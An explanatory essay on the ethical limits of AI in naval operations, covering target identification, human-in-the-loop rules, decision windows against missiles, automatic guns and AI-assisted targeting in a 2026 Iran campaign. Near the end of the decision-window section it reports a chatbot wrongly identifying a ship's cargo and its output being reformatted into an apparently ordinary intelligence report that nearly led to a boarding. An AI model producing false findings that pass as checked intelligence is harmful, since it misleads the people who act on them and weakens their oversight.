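# Ethical limits on the use of AI in maritime security and naval operations

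## From sensor to decision at sea, and where AI comes in

Navies and coastguards use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort sensor data, identify ships and aircraft, and recommend responses. Some systems can also carry out a response. The ethical questions concern what people must still know, decide and answer for when software does part of the work. These questions apply to a coastguard officer choosing which trawler to inspect as well as a warship captain deciding whether to fire a missile, and many of them involve software that controls no weapon.

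Maritime security has no agreed definition and is easiest to describe by its tasks. Surveillance means keeping a current picture of what is on, above and under the water. Protection covers merchant shipping and seabed cables and pipelines. Boarding and interdiction mean stopping a ship suspected of smuggling, piracy, illegal fishing or sanctions-breaking to inspect and perhaps seize it. Defence means countering attacks by missiles, aircraft, boats, submarines or mines. A coastguard cutter rarely has to defend against such attacks, but a frigate may do all four tasks on one deployment. It uses the same radars and software for each, although the law on using force differs sharply from task to task.

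Automation in these tasks is much older than the current interest in AI. Rule-based automation applies conditions that an engineer or a crew wrote down in advance, such as an alarm when an object inside a set range closes faster than a set speed. Ljulj, Štambuk and Slapničar, in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Naval Capability Development*, describe machine learning as the use of statistics to let computers find patterns in data that nobody explicitly programmed. Sailors can read a rule and work out what it will do with a given input, but with a learned model they have to rely on test results, which hold only for conditions like those of the tests.

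Machine learning and autonomy are separate properties, though people often confuse them. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that US warships have carried since 1980 as a last defence against missiles, could search, track and fire by itself long before the current wave of machine learning. An image classifier may use the newest learning methods but only display a label on a screen.

### Following one contact

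Suppose a frigate is escorting a tanker through a strait at dusk when a small object appears ten miles away, moving fast and broadcasting nothing. It could be a fishing skiff, a smuggler or an uncrewed boat packed with explosives. The crew responds from the combat information centre, the room where they combine sensor data and officers direct engagements.

The first step is to detect a vessel. Radar picks up echoes from waves as well as hulls, so conventional processing declares a detection only when an echo exceeds the surrounding background by a set margin. Lowering the margin increases the number of skiffs detected, but also the number of false detections from waves. A model trained on labelled echoes or camera images can often distinguish vessels from waves better than a single threshold can, at least in seas like those in its training data. The operator adjusts the sensitivity and watches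 the display, which does not show what the processing rejected.

After several detections of an object, the combat system opens a track, which records the object's position, course, speed and assigned identity. The older tracking method predicts where the object should be at the next radar sweep and attaches the best-fitting new detection. Sensor fusion combines reports from radar, cameras and radio receivers into one track. Learned methods help where traffic is dense and paths cross. Operators have to sort out duplicate and merged tracks. Tracks can also swap when two boats pass close together, which leaves a label such as "fishing vessel" on the wrong boat.

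The crew now has to identify the object. Merchant ships broadcast their identity and position by radio over the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Friendly military ships and aircraft can answer a coded radio challenge, known as identification friend or foe (IFF). Rule-based software compares these signals with databases and assigns an identity by fixed criteria. Neither signal is enough to identify the silent boat. Crews can switch AIS off or falsify it, small craft often carry none, and a missing IFF reply does not prove that a contact is hostile. A learned classifier can add an estimate based on the boat's shape in an infrared image or on how its route compares with thousands of earlier ones. But a score of 0.9 for "skiff" measures how closely the boat resembles training examples, not the probability that it is harmless. The crew can also call the boat by radio or send a helicopter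 to look.

Threat assessment depends on intent, which no sensor measures. Software has long ranked tracked objects by speed, heading and closest point of approach (how near an object will come if neither side turns). Machine learning can also compare a boat's movements with those that preceded past attacks, but attacks are rare, so there are few examples. A fishing boat hurrying home and a boat carrying a bomb toward a tanker may follow the same course for miles. The officer who has to tell them apart relies partly on knowledge that the sensors don't provide, such as yesterday's intelligence report or the timing of the local fishing season.

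The commander then decides whether to hail the boat, turn away, fire a warning shot, fire to stop it, or wait. Rules of engagement, the orders that set when and how a force may use weapons, limit the choice. So does the decision window, the time between having enough information to judge and the last moment a response can still work. Rule-based software pairs weapons with targets by range and type, while newer tools draw up and rank whole courses of action.

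If the order is to fire, computers aim the gun, as they have for generations. Weapons that recognise their target in an image use machine learning at this step. The crew can cease fire between bursts but cannot recall a shell already fired.

Review comes next, and it is easy to neglect when the boat turned away and nothing happened. Combat systems record the data automatically and learned tools can search the recordings, but people have to establish whether the identification was right. Their answer can now also affect later AI models. According to FedTech's *WEST 2026* (2026), the US Navy is deploying a Data Edge Collection Kit so that ships can gather operational data and retrain AI models with it while under way. If the boat that approached the frigate is labelled "hostile, deterred" in the training data when its skipper was only avoiding a collision, the next model will be trained on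 an error that nobody found.

The same thing happens within a single incident, where each step takes the previous step's label as its input. Unless designers make the system pass on the uncertainty with the label, a weak guess at a contact's identity can look like a fact by the time the commander reads it.

### Advice, supervision and autonomous fire

A decision-support system is software that advises a person, who may accept, change or reject the advice. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve each action, and a human on the loop if it acts without approval but a person supervises and can stop it. A Phalanx gun has a human on the loop in automatic mode and a human in the loop when an operator must press the firing key, so changing its mode can change its category.

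Other writers define the levels of autonomy differently. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Just Security, an online law journal, says that people routinely conflate semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous systems.

In the United States, the governing text has been the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force, and it requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons, once before formal development and again before fielding. One exemption from that senior review, well suited to ships, covers operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend a crewed platform against time-critical or saturation attacks (attacks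 by more weapons at once than the defenders could otherwise handle). These weapons still need ordinary approval and legal review. The exemption extends only to "materiel targets", a phrase that fits a missile or an uncrewed boat much more easily than a crewed skiff.

The directive applies only to weapon systems, so on a plain reading much of the software that shapes a decision before anyone fires falls outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the software-run chain from sensor to shot as a weapon system in its own right. The proposal is persuasive at sea, where a captain who fires on a boat because a screen labels it hostile relies on software for a large part of his decision. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered the directive updated within 90 days and reviewed every year, so the categories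 may well change.

The directive's 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), defines an "unintended engagement" as one that damages persons or objects that operators did not intend to target. This definition clearly fits a gun that fires at the wrong object. It fits less well when a crew deliberately fires at an object it has misidentified, which is the error that bad advice from a machine would tend to produce.

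### What navies are building

The US Navy's most prominent current plan is to use AI for advice at the level of a fleet rather than a single ship. Its Maritime Operations Centers are the headquarters from which a fleet's staff runs campaigns and directs task forces. There are ten, according to GovCIO Media's *Navy to Codify Data-Driven Warfare in Upcoming MOC Manual*, and U.S. Fleet Forces Command wants all of them fully certified by 2027. On 20 April 2026, Vice Admiral Mike Vernazza announced that AI in the centers would anticipate adversary actions and recommend courses of action to commanders (Taylor, 2026, *U.S. Navy embedding AI into Maritime Operations Centers, admiral says*). MeriTalk reports that he also named pairing weapons with targets as a possible use and said that none of this would replace the commander.

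At the same April event, Rear Admiral Susan BryerJoyner named three ways AI is already in use: aggregating data, generating courses of action, and exchanging data between machines to trigger rapid automated sequences (GovCIO Media, *Inside the Navy’s Push for Resilient, AI-Enabled Command Centers*, 2026). The first two are decision support. The third is harder to classify because the public description leaves unclear what the sequences do, and they may leave no point at which a person can accept or reject an action. BryerJoyner has also called it a priority to reduce hallucinations, the fluent but false statements that generative AI produces. In GovCIO Media's *Inside the Navy’s Push for Trustworthy AI at the Tactical Edge*, she adds that commanders will always take part in decisions and that staff must understand how the software arrives at a recommendation. These are officials' descriptions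 of their own programme, and they include no error rates.

The plan also comes as the Navy is rushing to adopt AI. In February 2026, FedTech reported that the chief of naval operations, Admiral Daryl Caudle, had told a conference he was "not satisfied" with the Navy's progress on AI; decision support and maritime domain awareness (the surveillance picture) were then still at the pilot stage. By July, the acting Navy secretary had signed a seven-page strategy for an "AI-first" fleet, which contains more than a dozen instructions and sets up an AI War Council, according to DefenseScoop (2026). *Navy develops strategy to weaponize data, AI* (Barrett, 2026) describes the strategy's first step as automatically capturing sensor and weapon data that ships would otherwise discard.

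The French Navy's *Stratégie d’Intelligence Artificielle pour la Guerre Navale* (2025) presents a programme called SIGNAL, whose stated aim is to understand better and gain enough warning to decide in time. The programme centres on an onboard data hub, a computer installation that combines data that older ships keep in separate systems. The navy built a prototype in a little over two years and has put it on several combat units, where crews first used it to manage the picture of shipping across a theatre. It plans to fit the hubs widely by 2030. By about 2035, it wants new ships to be designed around shared data, including for the time-critical functions of their combat systems.

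SIGNAL also describes the human role progressing from "man is the loop" (manual processing) to "man in the loop" and then, in 2030 to 2035, to "man over the loop". Unlike in the usage above, a person "in the loop" in the French scheme checks that a partly automated process is running normally and that its data are accurate, which is less than approving each action. At the last stage, people supervise machines precise and autonomous enough to keep working independently. The French Navy is thus openly planning for less human handling of data, at least, and two navies that both promise a human in the loop may be promising different things.

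### The duties that govern force

In armed conflict, the principle of distinction forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects. At sea, commanders usually apply it to vessels and aircraft. An enemy warship is a lawful target, but a merchant ship is one only if it makes an effective contribution to military action. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage. Commanders must also take feasible precautions, above all to verify what they are about to hit. Feasibility depends on the time and tools available, so a commander with better means of identification has less justification for not using them.

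A ship may use force in self-defence even when there is no state of war, but only against an attack that is under way or imminent, and only as much as it needs to end the danger. The frigate in the strait may fire if the boat is about to strike and nothing milder will stop it in time. Any dispute is then mostly about whether the attack is imminent, and the evidence for that is a track on a screen.

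Limits on force are strictest in law enforcement. In the *M/V Saiga (No. 2)* case of 1999, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that officers must avoid force as far as possible and, when it is unavoidable, use no more than is reasonable and necessary. They should first signal the vessel to stop, then fire across its bows, and use direct force only if those steps fail, after a warning and with every effort not to endanger life. Fleeing does not make a smuggler a target. The same track can therefore call for very different treatment depending on which body of law applies, and correctly classifying the boat does not settle which one does.

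The law is based on the moral idea that nobody should die because someone else did not make a reasonable effort to find out who they were.

### Why the sea is a hard setting

Civilian and military traffic share the same straits and the same airspace. A fishing boat can carry nets, migrants, weapons or a naval militia, and its hull looks the same in each case. Merchant ships change names, flags and owners. A contact at sea may be in view for only minutes, with nobody nearby to question, whereas a patrol on land can often question a neighbour or watch a building for a week.

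A frigate can be lost to one missile and may be hours from the nearest friendly ship, so waiting for certainty puts everyone on board at risk. The people in the other boat are just as far from rescue if the frigate's crew attacks them by mistake. Evidence also sinks, which makes it harder to review the decision honestly.

These difficulties are concentrated in straits, harbour approaches and coastal waters, where shipping and navies both do most of their work. The open ocean has fewer bystanders than any city, and a large warship there is not hard to recognise.

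### The case for using AI

Human watchkeepers miss things. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the US frigate *Stark* with two Exocet missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. A lookout gave the first warning of the missiles moments before impact, while the ship's Phalanx gun was on standby. Better detection software might have given the crew more time, but someone would still have had to activate the gun.

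The strongest argument for using AI to monitor sensors is that software does not tire. In the 1940s the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators on anti-submarine patrol could keep an effective watch, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people looking for rare signals began to miss more of them within half an hour. But a sailor who supervises software that is nearly always right must also watch for rare signals, in this case its errors, so some of the problem shifts to the supervisor.

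In February 2026 John Phelan, then Navy secretary, made the wider argument that the complexity of the battlespace "exceeds human cognition alone", according to FedTech. The claim is broad, but it is hard to dispute when applied to the volume of data.

Fewer mistaken attacks would be the greatest moral gain from AI, but also the least certain. In July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computerised combat system, Aegis, had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, while some of the crew reported it descending. Defenders of AI can fairly cite this as a case where people did worse than the machine. But correct data on board did not prevent the attack, so a better classifier would have saved nobody unless the crew had believed it. In *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, Babick asks, from a ship's officer's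 point of view, whether sailors will trust the tool enough to use it but not so much that they stop thinking. Still, the fair comparison is with tired people working from partial information. If a tool does reduce mistaken attacks, a navy that chooses not to use it also bears some responsibility for the mistakes it could have prevented.

Whether AI delivers these gains depends on three conditions of work at sea. First, there is more data than people can read, so software increasingly selects what reaches the officer on watch. This raises the question of who is responsible when the software ranks a warning too low for anyone to open it. Second, ships and sensors depend on one another's reports, so a captain may have to act on a track that began on another ship or an allied aircraft. It is unclear how far the captain may rely on that track when nobody on board can check where it came from.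 Third, some decisions must be made within seconds, and it is an open question whether a person who approves a machine's recommendation that quickly has exercised any judgment.

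## Short decision windows

The shortest decision windows at sea usually involve anti-ship missiles. A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the waves so that the Earth's curve hides it from the target's radar for as long as possible. Once it appears, simple geometry gives the time left before impact.

### From the horizon to the last useful shot

A ship's radar can first see a low-flying object at a distance, in kilometres, of about

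4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

with both heights in metres. The figure 4.12 allows for the atmosphere, which normally bends radar waves slightly downward and lets them reach a little past the visible horizon. For a radar 20 metres above the sea and a missile flying at 5 metres, the distance is 27.6 km.

The crew cannot use all of that distance. Suppose the ship has to hit the missile at least 10 km away, to leave room for a second attempt, and that its interceptor averages 800 metres per second. The interceptor needs 12.5 seconds to fly 10 km, so it must leave the ship 12.5 seconds before the attacking missile gets that close. The decision window is what remains:

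(27.6 km − 10 km) ÷ missile speed − 12.5 seconds

A missile flying at 290 metres per second, somewhat below the speed of sound, takes about 61 seconds to cover the 17.6 km, which leaves about 48 seconds. For a missile flying at 1,000 metres per second, nearly three times the speed of sound, about 5 seconds remain. Everything from detection to the order to fire must happen in the time that remains. A radar that turns once every four seconds would sweep past the faster missile at most twice in those 5 seconds.

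These inputs are illustrative assumptions and describe no particular ship or missile. Changing them one at a time shows which ones matter most.

| Assumption changed | First detection | Window at 290 m/s | Window at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 km | 48 s | 5 s |
| Radar at 40 m instead of 20 m | 35.3 km | 75 s | 13 s |
| Intercept at 5 km instead of 10 km | 27.6 km | 72 s | 16 s |
| Helicopter radar 300 m above the ship | 80.6 km | 231 s | 58 s |

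Earlier warning lengthens the decision window most. The helicopter extends it from 48 seconds to almost four minutes, provided that its radar can see that far and it passes the track to the ship without delay. Letting the missile come closer also gives the crew more time, but leaves less room for a second attempt. Quick software may be the only way to intercept the faster missile at 10 km, but nobody has time to review its answer. A navy that wants its officers to exercise judgment may therefore gain more from an airborne radar than from a faster classifier, although the captain then has to trust a sensor that is not on his own ship.

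### What crews in the Red Sea had

From October 2023 the US destroyer *Carney* defended shipping in the Red Sea against the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. Its captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson, said that dealing with an anti-ship ballistic missile took nine to 20 seconds from start to finish (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). A ballistic missile climbs high and falls steeply, so the horizon calculation does not apply to it, but it leaves people a similarly short time to act. In that time the crew had to judge whether the missile was inbound and whether the ship's weapons could reach it, then make sure nobody was on deck. Robertson said he needed complete confidence in the ship's systems and in his tactical action officers, who direct the fight from the combat information centre.

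A crew can do little fresh thinking in nine seconds. In *USS Carney*, the Navy's own account of the deployment (Rooney, 2024), crew members said they fell back on their training. They were mostly carrying out decisions that they and their superiors had rehearsed for months.

Most of the deployment did not require such fast decisions. On 19 October 2023 the *Carney* shot down 15 drones and four land-attack cruise missiles in ten hours, an average of about one every half hour. The weapons may have arrived in clusters, and Rooney does not give their spacing. Robertson told reporters that some targets were predictable enough for the crew to use the ship's five-inch gun and save its missiles. A crew with time to choose the cheaper weapon usually also has time to recheck the target, so the procedure for a ballistic missile need not apply to a slow drone.

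Lendon reports in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* that on 30 January 2024 a cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer *Gravely* before the ship's Phalanx gun destroyed it. Carl Schuster, a former US Navy captain, estimated that the missile was flying at about 600 miles per hour and was about four seconds from impact, which would put it only two-thirds of a mile away. The ship's longer-range missiles should have engaged it at eight miles or more, and officials have not explained why they did not. Lendon does not say whether the gun was in automatic mode.

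Destroying a missile so late is also dangerous because debris can still hit the ship. Schuster estimated that about 2 per cent of the debris might reach the ship from a slow cruise missile such as this one, and up to 70 per cent from a supersonic or ballistic missile. Waiting for certainty can therefore endanger a crew even when the last shot hits.

### Guns that fire without an order

In automatic mode, a Phalanx applies fixed tests to every object its search radar detects: whether it is approaching, whether its speed is within limits the operators have set, and whether its course could bring it into the ship. If the object meets all three criteria, the gun turns and fires, while a second radar tracks both the target and the bullets to correct the aim. The gun's own radars do not check IFF, so the system cannot distinguish a friendly aircraft that meets the criteria from a missile.

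People make the important choices before the target appears. The captain decides when to switch the gun to automatic and for how long. The crew sets the speed limits and blocks the arcs in which the gun would hit its own ship, and planners keep friendly aircraft and ships out of the line of fire. An operator can still order the gun to hold fire, but Schuster thought the *Gravely*'s burst lasted only two or three seconds, or 150 to 225 rounds at the gun's top rate of 4,500 a minute. A captain who selects automatic mode has in effect approved firing at anything that fits a description within a certain area and period.

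Accidents with the Phalanx gun show how such approval can go wrong. During an exercise in 1983, the US frigate *Antrim* destroyed a target drone at close range, and the wreckage skipped off the water into the ship, started a fire and killed a civilian instructor. In another exercise in 1989, the *El Paso* hit a drone, and the ship's Phalanx fired at it again as it fell. Rounds struck the bridge of the *Iwo Jima*, another US ship, and killed an officer. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship *Missouri* fired chaff (clouds of metallic strips that confuse radar) against an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on the nearby frigate *Jarrett*, in automatic mode, fired at the chaff and hit the *Missouri*, but killed no one. In 1996 the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down a US A-6 aircraft towing a target for it. Both airmen ejected safely, and investigators found that an officer had ordered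 the gun to fire before the aircraft was clear.

Only the *Jarrett* incident is plainly a failure of automatic mode. The gun followed its rule, but the people who had switched it on had not allowed for chaff from a nearby ship. In the *Yūgiri* case, a person gave the order and the aircraft was still shot down. Nobody can derive an accident rate from four incidents without knowing how many hours such guns have spent in automatic mode. People have also died because a gun was left off, as on the *Stark*. Human control of longer-range missiles does not prevent such errors either. In December 2024 the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea.

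### When checking takes longer than it saves

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes two sources of time pressure. Inherent time scarcity comes from the threat itself. The paper's example is a nuclear missile, which typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. A sea-skimming missile leaves even less time. Induced time scarcity comes from the tempo an organisation chooses, for instance when superiors press staff to keep up with their software.

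Checking an AI system's output may take as much time as the system saves, or more. This matters where time is inherently scarce, because the usual argument for AI there is that faster processing leaves people more time to think. Amoroso and colleagues reply that somebody has to check the output, and they give three reasons why this takes time. An officer cannot infer from a good average test score that a particular output is right. Learned systems can make mistakes that no person would make, and an enemy can try to provoke such mistakes. When the software's reasoning is opaque, working out why it reached its conclusion adds further delay.

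For example, suppose a crew needs 20 seconds of the 48-second window to identify a contact, which leaves the officer 28 seconds to decide. If software identifies the contact in two seconds, but the officer then spends 25 seconds confirming the answer with a second sensor and a neighbouring ship, he has 21 seconds left to decide.

But the example assumes that the crew's identification needs no checking, which gives the crew too much credit. A ship can also run some checks while it prepares to fire, so they add no time. And the amount of checking ought to depend on the harm a mistake would do. Amoroso and colleagues are writing about nuclear warning, where one false alarm could start a war. An object closing on a warship at 290 metres per second and five metres above the sea has few innocent explanations, and a mistaken intercept will usually waste only a missile.

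The checking argument is strongest for an object at several thousand metres, which could be an airliner, because a mistake may kill hundreds of people. The captain of the *Vincennes* had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. Software that identified it in two seconds would have left him most of that time to check, so AI could still help in such cases. But navies should measure the whole process, including the checking. Amoroso and colleagues also raise the legal problem of "putative" self-defence, in which a state honestly but wrongly believes it is under attack and responds with force. Lawyers disagree about whether such a mistake can justify the response.

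### When the organisation sets the pace

Amoroso and colleagues use Israeli targeting in Gaza as their example of induced scarcity. They rely on investigations that +972 Magazine and Local Call published in 2023 and 2024, in which the allegations come from unnamed sources. These sources said that software increased the number of targets produced from 50 a year to 100 a day, and that superiors judged staff by how many they produced. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by a system called Lavender before authorising a bombing, only to check that the target was male. The Israeli military has denied that it uses AI to identify people as terrorists and describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence.

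Amoroso and colleagues treat the accounts as sufficient to find a breach of the duty to take precautions. That is a strong conclusion to base on testimony from unnamed sources without an Israeli reply. A twenty-second final approval would also be a weaker sign of a breach if other analysts had studied the evidence for days beforehand, though the sources say they had not.

Still, the alleged 20 seconds matches the upper end of what the *Carney*'s captain described, and the comparison shows why the source of the pressure matters. Taking another minute on the *Carney* could have meant losing the ship. If the Gaza account is accurate, another minute per target would in most cases have meant only fewer approved targets that day. An incoming missile excuses an officer's haste in a way that a quota does not, and the superior who set the quota has even less excuse than the officer trying to meet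 it.

Software that speeds up targeting can reduce the time lawyers spend on each strike, even if no one intends it to. Defense One (2026) describes the usual American sequence for planned strikes. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places not to strike, a specialist matches weapons to targets, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences, and planners turn the result into orders. If software speeds up the first steps and the number of lawyers stays the same, a backlog of files builds up at legal review. The commander can then hire more lawyers, send them fewer files or let them spend less time on each. Only the last option requires neither more lawyers nor fewer files, and it can happen without an explicit decision.

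### The 2026 campaign against Iran

The US campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the obvious place to look for induced scarcity in naval warfare. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, announced that American forces had hit more than 5,500 targets (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, 2026). More than 60 were ships, according to The Jerusalem Post. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports that US forces reached the total within the first 11 days, an average of about 500 targets a day, or one about every three minutes.

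An interval of three minutes between targets does not show how long anyone had to decide on each one, because many teams can review targets at once and may have done much of the work long before the war. CSIS's *How to Lose a Navy in 10 Days* describes analysts refining target files "built over years". Weapons and aircraft also limit the pace, which had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day by the fourth week, as US forces turned to cheaper, short-range munitions (CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*). A campaign's speed is therefore poor evidence of how much AI contributed to it.

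Officials' statements provide better evidence. Cooper said that AI tools sift large amounts of data and cut work that took hours or days to seconds, and that humans always make the final decision to shoot, but he named no systems. In *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026), Central Command spokesman Captain Timothy Hawkins said that AI does the initial screening of incoming data so that analysts can concentrate on verification. Unnamed people familiar with the operations told Manson that the tools included Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data from more than 150 sources, and Anthropic's language model Claude. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven also identified the most important targets and helped to choose the weapons.

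AI thus played a real part in the campaign, and probably did more than sort data. But none of these statements connects AI to any of the 60 ships or gives the time a reviewer spent on a target. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the time available to review targets was "exceedingly small", but gave no figures. Induced scarcity is a plausible worry about this campaign, but the public evidence neither confirms it nor rules it out.

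Central Command created only some of the time pressure itself. In the early days of the war Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles, by Cooper's count, and every launcher or missile boat that survived could fire again. A useful test of urgency is whether the commander could have struck the same target a day later without putting anyone at greater risk. Strikes on a storage building or a damaged warship tied up at a pier could usually wait, but a strike on a missile boat leaving harbour usually could not. Yet a single campaign plan may set the same tempo for all of them.

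In the campaign's worst known error, a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy fires from ships and submarines, hit a girls' school in Minab on the first day and killed at least 156 people, most of them children. Burak Oktenli's *The Hour That Worked*, a guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, cites preliminary US findings that the targeting data were about nine years out of date, from a time when the building belonged to a military compound. He infers that the campaign's tempo removed the time in which someone would have checked the data, but concedes that outdated information also caused errors in slower campaigns, as when NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

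AI's role in the Minab strike remains unclear. In March, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) found no confirmation that planners had used AI in the strike. According to O'Connor, later press reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but as of 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

### How far speed justifies delegation

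The argument for letting machines fire without human approval is strong when a crew has only five seconds to respond. A person who must approve each shot at a supersonic missile will either approve by reflex or be too late, so requiring approval risks the crew's lives without adding meaningful human judgment. Navies have accepted this since they first deployed guns like the Phalanx.

Finding an enemy fleet and approving an attack on it are separate steps, so a navy can use AI to speed up the search and spend the time gained on the approval. Some military writers, whom Amoroso and colleagues cite, expect that commanders facing an enemy with AI will have to make decisions in seconds that they once had ample time to make. Fleet combat lends this some support, because the side that finds the other and fires first has a large advantage. But if both sides keep cutting the approval time because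 the other might, each has less time to think and neither gains a lead.

The five-second case therefore supports delegation only under similar conditions. The threat must set the deadline. The weapon must be defending people, within a limited area and for a limited time, against an object that few harmless things resemble, and a responsible officer must have authorised this in advance. The US directive's exemption for supervised defensive weapons closely matches these conditions. An attack on a ship in harbour meets hardly any of them.

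Oktenli defends authorising weapons in advance, though critics may object that this involves little judgment because the officer never sees the particular object. He cites the US raid on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, for which planners had matched bombs to bunkers long before the aircraft took off. The crews carried out choices that others had made without time pressure. He argues for moving human judgment to the point where people can exercise it properly. He admits that a few fixed sites, watched for years, are an easier problem than most of those in war, but maintains that even a fast campaign should keep a point at which somebody confirms that the data are still valid.

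The Minab strike complicates his case more than he allows. If the preliminary findings are right, somebody had classified the building as military years earlier, perhaps with ample time and sound reasons, and nobody had checked it since. Judgments made in advance also go out of date. A ship's authorisation for automatic fire may be sensible at midnight but dangerous by dawn, when a friendly helicopter is due back or the ship has entered a ferry route. It should therefore lapse after a few hours, or when the ship changes area, unless an officer renews it.

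Slowing down is better when the threat allows it. In its opening observations to *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross notes that militaries have recognised "tactical patience", a deliberate reduction in tempo, as a way to reduce civilian casualties. It wants armed forces to preserve enough time for human deliberation when they use decision-support systems. Patience carries risks at sea, since a ship that waits for a better look may lose its chance to fire first, and an escort cannot always choose where it sails.

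Crewed boats are among the hardest contacts to identify, but they often leave more time for a decision than missiles do. A boat closing at 40 knots from ten nautical miles takes about 15 minutes to reach a ship. That is enough time to fire a warning shot, which also gives evidence of the crew's intent, because a fishing skipper will probably turn when he sees the splash. A boat that first appears at one nautical mile leaves only 90 seconds, so ships have reason to search farther out and, where the mission permits, avoid crowded anchorages.

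Law enforcement usually allows more time still, but crews and staffs have to use it. In spring 2026 US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons, according to a CNN investigation based on unnamed sources and relayed by The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). According to CNN's account in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, an analyst in Hawaii had asked a chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship's cargo, and it identified the cargo wrongly. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard report, which other staff treated as ordinary intelligence. Officials stopped the operation when a closer look showed how the report had been produced. The ship posed no immediate threat, so somebody could have asked where the claim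 came from on the day the report arrived, but nobody did until a boarding team was getting ready and aircraft were in the air.

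## Large volumes of data

The staff who nearly sent a boarding team to the Chinese ship had one report to check. Most surveillance centres have time to look carefully at any one vessel, but not at all of them. RAND's *Maritime Domain Awareness Market and Capability Assessments*, a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, gives the area of ocean under US jurisdiction as 3.4 million square nautical miles. It warns that more sensors would produce more data than the department can easily process.

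### How thousands of vessels become a short list

A surveillance centre combines sources that each give incomplete information. AIS supplies names and positions, but only for ships that broadcast. Coastal radar gives positions without names and reaches little beyond the horizon. Some satellites carry synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. However, a satellite may pass over a given spot only every few days. Cameras show what a nearby vessel looks like. Intelligence reports may name a ship, its owner or its cargo without giving its position.

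Software matches these sources to one another, scores each track for signs of trouble and sorts the list. It can also direct another sensor to a vessel with a high score, and every step leaves fewer vessels in view. HS Today's *How Predictive Analytics Can Augment 'Tipping and Cueing' for Safer Seas* describes such cueing, in which a low-resolution sensor detects something and a sharper one takes a closer picture.

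| Filter | What goes forward | What people may never see |
|---|---|---|
| Where planners point the sensors | Areas they expect to matter | Boats elsewhere, or between satellite passes |
| Detection | Echoes and shapes above a set strength | Small, low or wooden boats |
| Matching with AIS | Objects without a matching broadcast | Vessels with a convincing false identity |
| Anomaly score | Tracks unlike past traffic | Smugglers who keep to the ferry route |
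| Ranking | The top of the list | Whatever remains when the shift ends |

Some filters now run before the data reach a person. IO+'s *How AI satellites are transforming maritime security* (2026) reports that the Irish company Ubotica makes software that lets a satellite discard useless images, such as pictures of cloud, in orbit. MarineLink's *MARTAC Integrates SEA.AI Maritime Machine Vision on USVs* relays a manufacturer's claim that its cameras classify contacts from uncrewed boats without a person reviewing the imagery. Discarding pictures of cloud does little harm, but it is riskier to discard pictures of an apparently empty sea, because nobody can check later whether it was empty.

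Analysts can count false alarms because someone has to check each one. They learn about misses only by luck, unless the centre regularly has people examine a random sample of what the filters rejected.

### What counts as unusual

*Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime* (2026) lists five kinds of anomaly that software looks for in AIS data: leaving the usual route, unexpected activity, late arrival in port, two vessels closely approaching each other, and entry into an illegal zone. A written rule can detect entry into an illegal zone. Detecting a departure from the usual route is harder because the software first needs a model of usual traffic.

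A common type of anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each vessel's track into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. After training on ordinary traffic, it reconstructs ordinary tracks more accurately than strange ones, so the reconstruction error serves as the anomaly score. *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) finds that such detectors often ignore context, and that adding the vessel's type and navigational status (such as under way, at anchor or fishing) makes their flags more relevant. A trawler that circles for hours is probably fishing, but the same track would be unusual for a tanker. Weather is also relevant because normal traffic includes detours around rough seas, so *Rarity-Gated Context Conditioning for Offline Imitation Learning-Based Maritime Anomaly Detection* (2026) pairs tracks with weather records.

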